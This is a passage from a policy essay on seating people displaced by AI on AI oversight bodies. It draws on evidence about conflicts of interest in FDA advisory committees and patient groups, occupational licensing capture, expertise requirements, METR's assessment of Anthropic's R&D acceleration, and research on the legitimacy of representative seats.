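None of these studies shows that a financial tie changed anyone's vote. Kanter and Mankowitz did not examine votes, and Rand and colleagues did not design their study to measure speakers' influence. Mandeville and colleagues tested whether undeclared interests made NICE more likely to recommend a treatment, but they had too few decisions to get a clear answer. In a reply, *Financial interests of patient organisations*, Jeremy Taylor remarks that they went looking for a smoking gun and could not show an effect. Taylor disclosed in the article that at the time he led National Voices, a coalition of charities that accepts drug-company money. His observation is accurate, but a test with so few decisions could easily have missed a real effect.

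The Canadian evidence has a similar problem. Lexchin compared 268 submissions from patient groups about whether public drug plans should pay for particular medicines. Groups with money from the drug's maker were positive in 191 of 216 submissions (88%), and groups with no industry money were positive in 22 of 23 (96%). This is weak evidence that funding has no effect, because groups without industry money were rare and nearly all submissions were positive. Patients already wanted the medicines, so funding could do little to make them more favourable.

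Genevieve Kanter had earlier run a much stronger test on the committees' voting members, most of whom were scientists. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), published under the name Pham-Kanter, she compared members who had financial ties with members who had none, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The table shows her odds ratios and what each would mean if members without ties voted for the sponsor 60% of the time.

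| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Votes for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

The pattern suggests that ties to rival companies may partly cancel out. It does not prove that payments changed votes, since a company may choose advisers who already think well of its drug. Two earlier, smaller studies found no significant link, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (*The Milbank Quarterly*, 2016). Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found the evidence on members' votes mixed. The evidence on public speakers was more consistent, and showed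 that those with financial conflicts were more likely to favour approval.

Nobody seems to have run a test of this size on patient representatives, and it would be difficult. Suppose researchers compared 25 representatives who had ties to the sponsor with 210 who had none, and 70% of those without ties voted for approval. They would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if about 93% or more of those with ties voted for approval. An AI body with one displaced member would not have enough data for a statistical test for decades. It would have to judge her ties by how much pressure they could put on her.

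### Patients who object to prices

Patient advocates object to the assumption that they will support whatever a company sells. Houÿez and Delaye, who work for a European federation of rare-disease groups, write in *How Patients Can Contribute to the Assessments of Health Technologies* (2025) that patients are often the first to criticise a price that seems too high for the benefit. They mention Scotland, where the medicines body invites patients to comment on whether a drug's benefits justify its price.

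Houÿez and Delaye also describe a case from 2003, when European regulators were considering a growth hormone for severe weight loss in people with HIV. The federation asked AIDS organisations across Europe for their views. One supported the drug, one opposed it and the great majority abstained. The regulators' committee decided not to recommend it, and Houÿez and Delaye say the lack of demand from patients was a key reason.

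These examples show that patient groups can be independent, but not how often they are, because Houÿez and Delaye do not count the cases in which patients criticised a price. Lexchin's figures are consistent with these examples, since a patient can praise a drug and still object to its price. HIV groups were also unusually well organised. When drug companies in the 1990s invited selected patient advocates onto company-run advisory boards, the HIV groups set up their own boards, whose members organised the meetings and questioned the companies together. A company would have found it harder to win over a whole board than one advocate it had picked itself.

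### AI companies, unions and retraining

AI companies already pay for programmes that unions run. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI. Microsoft is providing $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million over five years and Anthropic $500,000 in the first year, according to CBS News' *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI*. OpenAI says $2 million of its share is in-kind support, including engineering help and computing access.

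The academy's budget comes to about $13 for each of the union's 1.8 million members. The AFT gets most of its money from members' dues, so it depends far less on this funding than the American Pain Foundation did on drug companies. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the union's president, Randi Weingarten, has said the union does not support a national moratorium on building data centres. Nothing suggests that the academy's funding led to this position, and many unions without such funding share it. But if a teachers' union nominated someone to an AI regulator, the regulator's other members would want to know about the academy.

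Construction unions have more at stake. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, partnered with OpenAI in March 2026 to expand training and apprenticeships (NABTU 2026). In April it agreed a deal with Microsoft that includes free AI courses, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026). Jobs matter more to these unions than training partnerships do. Mills Rodrigo reports that spending on data-centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in private non-residential construction. One electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. Unions that build data centres have been among the leading opponents of moratoriums.

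A list of donors would not show this, because the benefit reaches union members as wages. Nor are the building trades captured in the ordinary sense. They represent their members well, but those members' interests differ from those of a laid-off insurance clerk. Other unions, including National Nurses United, the Association of Flight Attendants and a professors' association, take the opposite side and support a federal bill to pause data-centre construction, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026). A government that wanted a friendly labour member could therefore choose one from a union that gains from AI, without any company paying anyone.

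People who have already lost work may have closer contact with retraining programmes than with unions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft are funding RAISE US, a nonprofit that aims to retrain American workers (Constantin, 2026, *RAISE US*). It started with more than $500 million (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). This may do a great deal of good, but programmes funded by AI companies could also become an obvious place for officials to look for a displaced person who speaks well and has a hopeful story. Someone who found a new career through such a programme might sincerely prefer retraining to a levy on AI companies, and people who were not helped by retraining would be less likely to get the seat.

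An employer that funds no group can still restrict what a displaced person says, because severance agreements often include a promise not to criticise the company. A candidate who made that promise might have to keep quiet about the experience that qualified her for the seat.

### When a trade runs its own regulator

Occupational licensing boards show how a group with most of the votes can use a regulator for its own benefit. American states let these boards decide who may work in many occupations, including dentistry and barbering. Rebecca Haw Allensworth found in *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) that on 85% of 1,790 boards, the law reserves most seats for people who work in the occupation.

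A rule can make each member of a trade much better off while costing everyone else too little to notice. Suppose a board requires a human translator to check every machine translation. If 10,000 translators each gain $5,000 a year and 50 million customers each pay $2 more, the translators gain $50 million and the customers lose $100 million, but each customer has little reason to attend a hearing over $2. The translators can also argue that human checks prevent dangerous mistakes, and for medical leaflets they may be right.

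North Carolina's dental board had six dentists elected by other dentists, along with a hygienist and one consumer member. When beauty salons and shopping-mall kiosks began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and rarely about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

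Strict licensing can protect patients, but Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) found that new Air Force recruits from states with strict rules for dentists did not have healthier teeth than recruits from states with lenient rules. Dentists in the strict states also charged more. States differ in other ways, and legislatures write many of the rules, so the study does not isolate the effect of letting dentists run the licensing boards.

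A displaced person with one seat out of thirteen would be more like the consumer member of North Carolina's dental board, who could not stop its six dentists, than like the dentists themselves. A single vote rarely decides a result, so she could steer the body only with allies, most likely professional associations. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, and the state's licensing department welcomed the law as protection for both patients and therapists' jobs. Both may be good reasons. But a body full of professional representatives could pass a similar rule for one occupation after another, each with a plausible safety argument, and customers would lose cheaper services that were safe enough.

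Displaced people would not always want such rules. A ban on AI therapy helps therapists who still have patients, but a therapist who has already left the occupation may, out of self-interest, seek compensation or a retraining grant from AI companies or taxpayers instead.

A displaced person who holds a seat might also find an ally in a large AI company. Suppose a developer offers to pay into a compensation fund for displaced people if the regulator makes such payments a condition of a licence. The developer would gain her support without paying her anything, and its smaller competitors could not afford the payments. Customers would face higher prices and less competition. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists" (1983), after the illegal sellers and religious campaigners who both benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales.

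### What would reduce the risks

Public funding is the most direct remedy for a poor group's dependence on industry. Germany's Federal Joint Committee, whose patient representatives can speak but not vote, pays for a staff unit to support them. An AI body could do the same, or a levy on AI companies could fund an organisation of displaced people through an independent trust. The companies would still be paying, but none could withdraw its money because the group criticised it. If a minister controlled the grant, the group might be afraid to criticise the government. Public funding can also be cut, as happened in Canada in the 1990s. A well-funded group is better able to pursue its own interests, so this remedy may slightly increase the risk that displaced people steer the body.

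Disclosure is less burdensome, but it works only if officials ask the right questions. The FDA's form for committee members covers relationships with advocacy groups under the heading "Other Involvements", in a section that takes up about 2% of the form. Kanter and Mankowitz want a clearer form. In Scotland, patient organisations declare their drug-company funding each time they contribute, and the published appraisals show what share of their income it makes up. For an AI body, the form should also cover severance agreements, who paid for a candidate's retraining, and any work that the nominating organisation's members get from AI companies.

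The companies should have to report their payments too. When Mandeville and colleagues asked the 53 organisations to clear up discrepancies in their funding records, 27 did not reply and 17 declined to provide data. The manufacturers' disclosures gave the most complete picture, although only about a third of manufacturers had published any. France requires manufacturers to report all payments to patient organisations in a public database. Canada has no such requirement, and *Information About Canadian Patient Groups' Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding* (Lexchin, 2025) found the country's voluntary records incomplete and inconsistent.

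Disclosure lets other members judge what they hear, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Declaring an interest rarely kept anyone out at NICE, which invited 20 of the 21 patient representatives who declared a relevant interest when nominated and 23 of the 25 who declared none. Taylor thinks organisations should declare their conflicts but not lose their place because of them. That is reasonable for witnesses, but members with a vote should meet a higher standard.

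That higher standard is recusal, in which a member sits out a decision. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, covers 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids. The FDA issued 496 invitations to members, and members withdrew 15 times (about 3%), either by choice or because they had to. The FDA let one member take part despite shares in two competing companies, and seven times authorised members to take part despite ties that might make them look biased. Kanter and Mankowitz want the FDA to publish these authorisations. FDA officials told GAO that federal ethics regulations generally prohibit this, so the reform may require changing them.

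Recusal suits decisions about one company. A displaced member should leave the room when the body considers her former employer, the supplier of the software that replaced her, or a company that funds her organisation. But if she had to leave whenever the body discussed jobs, the seat would be pointless. Recusal would also be awkward for general rules, because if several AI companies funded her organisation, she would have to miss every vote on the industry. The companies' influence would not cancel out, as ties to a drug's maker and its competitors seemed to do in Pham-Kanter's study, because rival AI companies may all oppose the same levy.

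The FDA can also seat people who openly represent an interest. Its opioid committees may include an industry representative who is exempt from the conflict rules but has no vote. A displaced person could sit on an AI safety regulator on the same terms. She could speak freely for displaced people, and no one would worry about a biased vote because she wouldn't have one.

Term limits give companies less time to win over a member. Most FDA committee members serve for up to four years. But a member who knows when her term will end has to think about her next job, and companies can reward her after she leaves. Mandeville and colleagues cite an investigation that found payments from drug companies to FDA advisers up to eight years after they had served. The usual remedy is to ban former members from working in the industry for a time, which would be harsh on someone who got the seat because she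 had lost her job. A one-year ban that covered only companies the body had regulated, with pay for that year, would be fairer.

Rotating members would do little to stop displaced people from steering the body, because the next member would have much the same interests. Limiting them and their likely allies to a minority of the votes would do more, as would outside review of the body's reasons, particularly for rules that reserve work for humans. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that a third party watch the regulator and the firm, and that rival groups be allowed to compete for that role. A body that oversees AI could likewise reopen nominations at the end of each term and transfer the seat if another organisation showed that it represented displaced people better.

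## Whether expertise requirements rule out affected people

A displaced person who has no conflict of interest may still not qualify for a seat. A technical body can require its members to understand the evidence, have no stake in what they decide, and have clearance to see confidential material. Each requirement has a sensible purpose but could exclude many people who have lost work to AI.

### The EU's scientific panel

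The European Union applies versions of all three requirements to its scientific panel, whose 60 experts advise the officials enforcing the AI Act. Under *Article 68* of the Act, members must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of every company that provides AI systems, and keep what they learn confidential. They must also "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", so no member could serve as the delegate of a union or an association of displaced people.

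The definition of expertise is fairly broad. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out the scientific panel's detailed rules, accepts "sociotechnical" expertise and knowledge of AI's impacts or of the sectors that use it. But the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked applicants for a PhD or equivalent experience, and for "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. A clerk who watched an insurer automate its claims department would not qualify, though she might seem to have the knowledge the regulation describes. A labour economist who had never lost a job could qualify, as could a machine-learning researcher who had lost hers to AI.

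Displaced people would pass the independence test more easily than many AI researchers. The test excludes anyone who works for or has a contract with a company that develops AI systems or markets them under its own name. An insurer that buys software from such a company is normally only a customer, so a clerk it made redundant is independent. A translator who now earns a living correcting a developer's machine translations is probably not independent.

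Applicants must also declare any post in the past five years in which they defended an opinion on AI, and any copyright that the panel's work might affect. Many illustrators would have such copyrights. Declaring an interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant, and officials can appoint her but keep her out of particular discussions or votes.

The panel's strict confidentiality rules keep most members from reading AI companies' documents, whatever their background. At least a third of the members must authorise a request for documents, and only the member leading the task and the contributors, normally two, may read them. The other 57 have to rely on their colleagues, and a displaced member could do the same. Where a body requires full security vetting, debts from a long spell without work might count against a displaced candidate. American security clearance guidelines treat unpaid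 debts as a concern, but they list loss of employment among the circumstances that can excuse them.

Pay could be a bigger obstacle. The Commission pays members only for tasks they lead or contribute to, and otherwise covers their travel. A professor still receives her university salary while she attends a meeting, but an unemployed member would attend unpaid.

Most of the panel's members work in academia, according to the European Commission. In October 2026 they held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models and on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI. Requiring scientific training is easy to defend for such subjects but harder to defend for all 60 seats, since the panel's work can also include the economic effects of AI. Displaced people can still give evidence if the panel holds a hearing, which three members can propose. Civil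 society groups have places on the separate advisory forum, whose members the Commission appointed at the same time, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

### Members from outside the main profession

A non-specialist with a seat will have little effect if she stays quiet or follows the specialists. In *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022) studied 49 meetings of panels that advise the FDA on whether to approve medical devices. The abstract lists 536 voting members and the tables list 526, with each person counted once per meeting attended. Three quarters were physicians and 12% were biostatisticians. The other 13% included engineers, pharmacists, bioethicists and epidemiologists.

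Members who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians spoke about 213 fewer words per meeting than physicians, when the average member spoke about 1,250. Their odds of voting against approval were about 2.4 times those of physicians. If 20% of physicians voted against a device, that would correspond to about 37% of these other members voting against it.

The FDA chose these members for their professional expertise, not as patients, so the results are weak evidence of how a displaced clerk would vote. They do suggest that people outside the dominant profession need not go along with it. But the FDA picks experts to suit the device. It may call in an engineer when a device looks troublesome, and the device could then explain the votes. The abstract also describes these members as more likely to vote against the majority, but the difference was not statistically significant.

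Patients could speak during the public hearings at panel meetings, but voting members asked questions at only 10 of the 49 hearings and questioned patients at only two. A displaced person who appeared as a witness might get a similar reception, which is an argument for giving her a seat.

A German committee that advises on which medicines pharmacies may sell without a prescription has been selective about requiring competence. *Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification (switch) in Germany* (Gauld, 2019) reports interviews with 32 people, including ten committee members. The members wanted to hear from consumers but thought the scientific discussions too difficult for a consumer representative. Yet the committee's doctors and vets vote on medicines for both people and animals. One voting member said of medicines for snakes and fish, "I have no idea what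 to vote for".

The committee also has non-voting members, one of whom reported feeling "not a real member". Some missed most of the meetings. They were mainly health professionals and industry representatives, so lack of training is unlikely to explain their absence. A displaced person in a non-voting seat could also lose interest, however well she understood the papers. The patient organisation that Gauld interviewed did not consider a seat a priority, partly because it doubted it could find one person to cover so many medical conditions.

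### Doing a science and discussing it

People who cannot do research can still learn to discuss it well. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Harry Collins tested his own interactional expertise after more than 30 years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In 2006, nine of these physicists compared his written answers to technical questions with those of another physicist in the field. Seven could not tell which were which, and two took Collins for the physicist.

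People can have contributory expertise without a degree. Collins and Evans re-examine Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated their hills. Government scientists fenced in some sheep to test a treatment for the soil. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. The farmers were uncertified experts on hill sheep, but they were not experts on radioactive caesium.

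The insurance clerk, similarly, may know better than any engineer which claims the software gets wrong, and a body that tests such software should want her for this reason. That knowledge would not help her judge whether a model could evade monitoring. Collins and Evans also separate expertise from political rights. On their account, being affected by AI might entitle the clerk to a say in what society does about it, but it would not make her an expert. Their theory therefore supports more public involvement in some technical decisions and less in others.

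### How AIDS activists learned enough

American AIDS activists acquired interactional expertise and used it to change how researchers tested drugs. The sociologist Steven Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, calls this an unusual instance of lay participation in medical research. In the late 1980s, trials of AIDS drugs often excluded people who took other medicines, including drugs that prevented a deadly pneumonia. The activists pointed out that strict rules could produce worse data, because desperate patients would hide what they were taking, share pills with friends, or drop out if they suspected they were on a placebo.

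The activists knew this because they knew the patients, but they had to learn virology, statistics and trial design before researchers would take them seriously. They found allies among scientists who already favoured looser entry rules. Trials began to admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines. By the early 1990s activists had votes on the government committees that oversaw research on AIDS drugs.

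This took about three years and a great deal of support. ACT UP, the best-known group, formed in 1987, and its members began to join the trial committees around 1990. One of them, Mark Harrington, had no scientific training and compiled a glossary of more than 50 pages that the group shared with other members. Iris Long, a chemist with many years of experience in drug research, taught them how trials worked. Many leading activists were well educated, and they had a large protest movement behind them.

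The AIDS activists' success also divided their movement. Those who had mastered the science grew apart from those who had not, and in 1992 some of the New York activists who specialised in treatment left to form their own organisation. A displaced person who spent years learning about AI could lose touch with other displaced people in the same way.

She would also start with less help. Ten hours of study a week for two years is about 1,000 hours, which at £20 an hour would cost £20,000, excluding teaching. Members of the EU's scientific panel serve renewable two-year terms, so someone who began studying on appointment would be ready only as her first term ended. A body that wanted displaced members to work on technical questions would do better to train and pay them before appointment and give them a technical adviser afterwards. Some of the training would be wasted on people who found other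 work, and knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly.

The FDA asks less of its patient representatives. They must have personal experience of a disease as a patient or carer, know about most treatments and research for it, and comply with federal ethics rules, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*. They also get access to confidential information. An ordinary patient can therefore meet the FDA's requirements for competence, independence and confidentiality, although some committees have no patient representative and some representatives cannot vote.

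### Separating the evidence from the decision

Many health bodies reduce how much patients need to know by separating assessment from appraisal. Assessment means working out what the evidence shows, such as how well a drug works, for whom and at what cost, and appraisal means deciding what to do about it. At NICE, academics examine the company's evidence before the committee, which includes lay members, makes a recommendation.

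Suppose an assessment finds that a drug costs £32,000 for each extra year of good health, and that the true figure could be anywhere from £24,000 to £50,000. It takes an economist to produce these numbers, but economists have no special authority on whether to spend that much when the money could treat other patients, or on how much uncertainty to accept.

The American device panels make a similar division. Before voting on approval, members gave separate opinions on whether the device was safe and whether it worked. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues counted 136 cases in which a member was confident of one but not the other. The member voted against approval in 76 of these cases, voted for it in 43, and abstained in 17. In 29 of the 43 votes for approval, the member thought the device safe but was unsure that it worked. Some of the disagreement was probably about how much proof to demand, which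 is a question for appraisal.

The division also limits the role of patients' accounts. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle-wasting disease, although its advisory committee had voted seven to three against it because of weak evidence. Hundreds of patients, relatives and other supporters had attended the committee's meeting. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Ellis Unger, an FDA official who challenged the approval, as saying that the agency should listen to patients about "what matters to them" but not base approvals on anecdotes that the data do not support. By the same reasoning, displaced people could tell an AI body how much warning workers need before a wave of job losses, but their testimony could not establish that such a wave was coming.

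### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The same division can be tried on a real question about AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the speedup comes from AI now doing part of the research. The answer matters to workers because faster progress could bring job losses sooner.

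METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers.

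Suppose an oversight body with a displaced member had to decide how to respond. It would face several different questions.

| Question | Judgement needed | Depends on redacted evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are the models improving? | Technical | Partly, although the main benchmark analysis is public |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Technical | Yes |
| Will bottlenecks slow progress down? | Technical | Yes |
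| Has the company reached its warning threshold? | Technical on the measurements, value on how sure to be | Partly |
| Should the company have to publish the evidence? | Technical on what rivals would learn, value on what the public should know | Yes |
| How much notice of rapid change should workers get? | Mainly value | No |

A displaced member would have to rely on specialists to judge the size and causes of the acceleration, but most specialists are not much better placed to judge them. Because of the redactions, an AI professor outside METR and Anthropic cannot check the 80% estimate any more than the insurance clerk can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a call for Congress to subpoena the company and see the full report. An oversight body with similar powers could show the evidence to all its members, including the displaced one.

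A member displaced by AI who saw confidential evidence would have to keep secrets from the people she represented. METR dealt with a similar problem by keeping the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. The member could tell the people she represented that she had seen the evidence and whether she thought it supported the body's decision. They would then be relying on her word and not only on the company's.

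The warning threshold combines technical and value judgements. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company admitted, in a confidential version that METR read, that the pace might plausibly have more than doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

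Suppose a rule required a public warning once the rate of AI progress had doubled, and the evidence gave a 40% chance that it had. A warning would have a 60% chance of being a false alarm, and staying silent would have a 40% chance of leaving people unaware of a real change. Warning is the better choice if leaving them unaware would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Specialists can estimate the 40%, but comparing the two harms is a value judgement. Someone who lost her job without notice could help the other members make that judgement.

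She might also notice some technical mistakes. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one and had relied on a small sample. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but thought the company's evidence was not enough to show it. A careful reader with no training in AI could understand that distinction and perhaps spot the miscounted answer.

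The specialists were not fully independent either. One member of METR's team for the November assessment had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A displaced member would have different interests and would not need Anthropic's goodwill to continue her work.

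### Values inside the evidence

Critics of this division object that nobody can separate facts from values so cleanly. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), a reply to Collins and Evans, Sheila Jasanoff argued that the public should also be able to challenge how experts frame a problem. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, but it did not estimate how many people would lose work, and it is uncertain how its measurements relate to wider abilities. A displaced member who joined only for the final decision would be too late to ask for that estimate of job losses. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, so the company helped decide which facts the evaluators could establish.

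Values can affect the measurements themselves. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas discusses pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers in a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and reached different tumour counts. When a slide is doubtful, reporting a tumour risks a false alarm and reporting none risks missing a danger, so someone has to decide which mistake to avoid.

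METR's analysts had comparable choices to make. They estimated that Anthropic's progress on a combined benchmark score was 1.9 times its earlier rate, or 1.4 times when they included models from all developers. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Which figures an analyst emphasised might depend on whether they were more worried about missing an acceleration or raising a false alarm.

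The objection is especially strong in AI because the methods are so new. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and argues that safety standards cannot rest on opaque judgement. A technical finding in AI may depend much more on the personal judgement of whoever produced it than one in medicine, where researchers have had decades to agree on how to run a trial.

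Experts can also bring values into a decision when the rules forbid it. Some members of the German medicines committee discussed the social implications of selling emergency contraception without a prescription, although these were outside the official criteria. Gauld was told that many also considered costs to patients. Because consumers were excluded, the committee discussed social questions without a consumer's answers to them.

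This is a good argument for involving displaced members early, but not for giving everyone the same role at every stage. Displaced members could help choose the questions before an assessment begins, as patient organisations can when they comment on the scope of a NICE appraisal. Specialists could then report their results under several assumptions and explain which assumptions affected the results most. If a finding held under all of them, the displaced members would have less reason to worry about the specialists' values. If a finding changed with the assumptions, the whole body could discuss which ones to accept before deciding what to do.

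## Whether seats make decisions more accepted

A body can separate facts from values carefully and still make rules that many people refuse to accept. Supporters of seats for displaced people expect the seats to reduce this resistance by making the body more legitimate. Political theorists use "legitimate" in two senses. A body is legitimate in the moral sense if it has a right to decide, whatever anyone thinks of it. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people believe it has this right, which leads them to put up with decisions they dislike.

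People can believe a body is legitimate when it isn't, or fail to trust one that is. A council that seats a displaced person and then ignores her might convince the public that it treats displaced people fairly. A fair and careful regulator might be so little known that nobody trusts it. Polls and experiments measure only what people believe, so they can't settle the moral case for seats, which rests on arguments such as the all-affected principle.

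The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people taking part in decisions, directly or through representatives, and output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve their problems. Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the process in between, including how open and accountable it is and whom officials consult.

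Suppose an AI regulator requires employers to give notice before they replace staff with AI. Input depends on whether displaced people helped make the rule, throughput on whether the regulator published its evidence and answered objections, and output on whether workers get the notice in time. A seat improves input almost by definition. It improves throughput only if the member sees the papers early enough to question them, and output only if she makes the rule better. Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that a well-run process cannot make up for a lack of either. A biased or secretive process can still discredit both.

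### Whom people want on a committee

The Netherlands delays insurance cover for some very expensive medicines while officials assess them and negotiate the price. In December 2021, Scheijmans, van der Wal and colleagues surveyed about 1,100 Dutch adults on who should sit on the committee that decides (*Views and opinions of the general public*, 2025). Respondents could choose several groups.

| Group | Share who wanted it on the committee |
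|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.5% |
| Scientific researchers | 79.8% |
| Patients | 60.3% |
| Ethicists | 39.6% |
| Drug company representatives | 29.0% |
| Citizens | 26.5% |
| Legal experts | 20.5% |
| Economists | 19.0% |
| Hospital board representatives | 16.1% |

Patients had more than twice as much support as citizens. The average respondent chose about four of the nine groups, so many people may have left citizens out because they preferred other groups, without objecting to citizens. Scheijmans and colleagues did not ask for reasons, but a plausible one is that patients know what the disease is like, while ordinary citizens have neither that experience nor medical training. If people think about AI in the same way, they would want engineers on an oversight body first. They would also prefer a displaced person to someone chosen by lot, though advocates of citizens' panels would expect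 the reverse.

Respondents supported including patients, but most did not want patients to make the final decision. If the committee could not agree, 40% wanted the majority to decide, 26% wanted physicians to have the deciding vote, and 16% wanted researchers to have it.

Respondents may not have thought much about these preferences, since nearly 90% had never heard of the policy. Few wanted economists on the committee, yet when the survey described an expensive cancer drug, those who refused to fund it most often said it cost too much for the benefit. People may also sympathize more readily with patients than with displaced people, because anyone can fall ill but many people think AI will never take their job.

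Most research on public opinion about AI covers general attitudes to its risks and benefits, not choices between particular ways of regulating it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, whose features varied at random. A proposal that put safety before innovation was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. A proposal that gave authority to governments was only about three points more likely to be chosen than one that let technology firms regulate themselves.

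That small advantage disappeared for AI in the workplace, where people showed no clear preference between governments and firms. They could not choose workers or unions, so the result may reflect doubts about both options. In a Pew Research Center survey conducted in August 2024 and published in 2025, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

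There is less polling on whether workers should have a say. In 2025 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, commissioned a poll of 2,600 adults, half of whom wanted a say in how AI is used at work and in the wider economy. This doesn't show that they wanted reserved seats on a regulator, and the TUC had an interest in the result.

### Panels with and without women

The best experiments on who sits on a panel concern women. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2018), in *All Male Panels?*, showed a representative sample of Americans an invented news story about an eight-member state legislative committee. The committee was either all men or half women, and it either raised or lowered penalties for sexual harassment.

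When the committee raised the penalties, its membership made no difference to whether people thought the decision was right. When it lowered them, people objected less to the decision if half the members were women. Whatever the committee decided, people trusted it more and thought the process was fairer when it included women. *All Male Panels Erode Citizens’ Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy*, a summary of the research, adds that women's presence improved views of the process even when the subject was the mistreatment of farm animals.

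They later ran a similar experiment with more than 17,000 people in 12 democracies (*Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*, 2025). This time, respondents read about an eight-member city council that required workplace training on sexual harassment. Some read that the council was balanced because a new rule made every party run equal numbers of men and women. The table shows how much higher each balanced council scored than an all-male one, in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the percentages show the share of people who read about the all-male council and gave it a lower score than the average person gave the balanced one. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

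| Council | Rating of the decision | Rating of the process |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no rule mentioned | +0.30 (62%) | +0.85 (80%) |
| Balanced because of the rule | +0.23 (59%) | +0.74 (77%) |

The effects on how people judged the process are very large for a change of one phrase in a short article. This is probably partly because one of the three questions about the process told people to think about the council's gender composition before judging its fairness. But according to Newswise, the earlier American result held even when people only saw photographs of the committee and nobody drew their attention to gender.

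The small difference between the rows is encouraging for reserved seats, because people hardly seemed to mind that a rule had produced the balance. But one displaced member out of thirteen may have much less effect than four women out of eight. Women are also half the population, and most people already know that politics has long excluded them, whereas many may never have thought about whether displaced workers sit on AI bodies.

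Evidence on workers is weaker. Barnes and Saxton (2019), in *Working-Class Legislators and Perceptions of Representation in Latin America*, found that people in 18 countries rated their legislature more highly where more of its members came from the working class. Those countries may also differ in other ways that improve people's opinion of their legislature. No published experiment appears to have tested how people react to a displaced worker on a body that oversees AI.

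#### When a group votes itself a benefit

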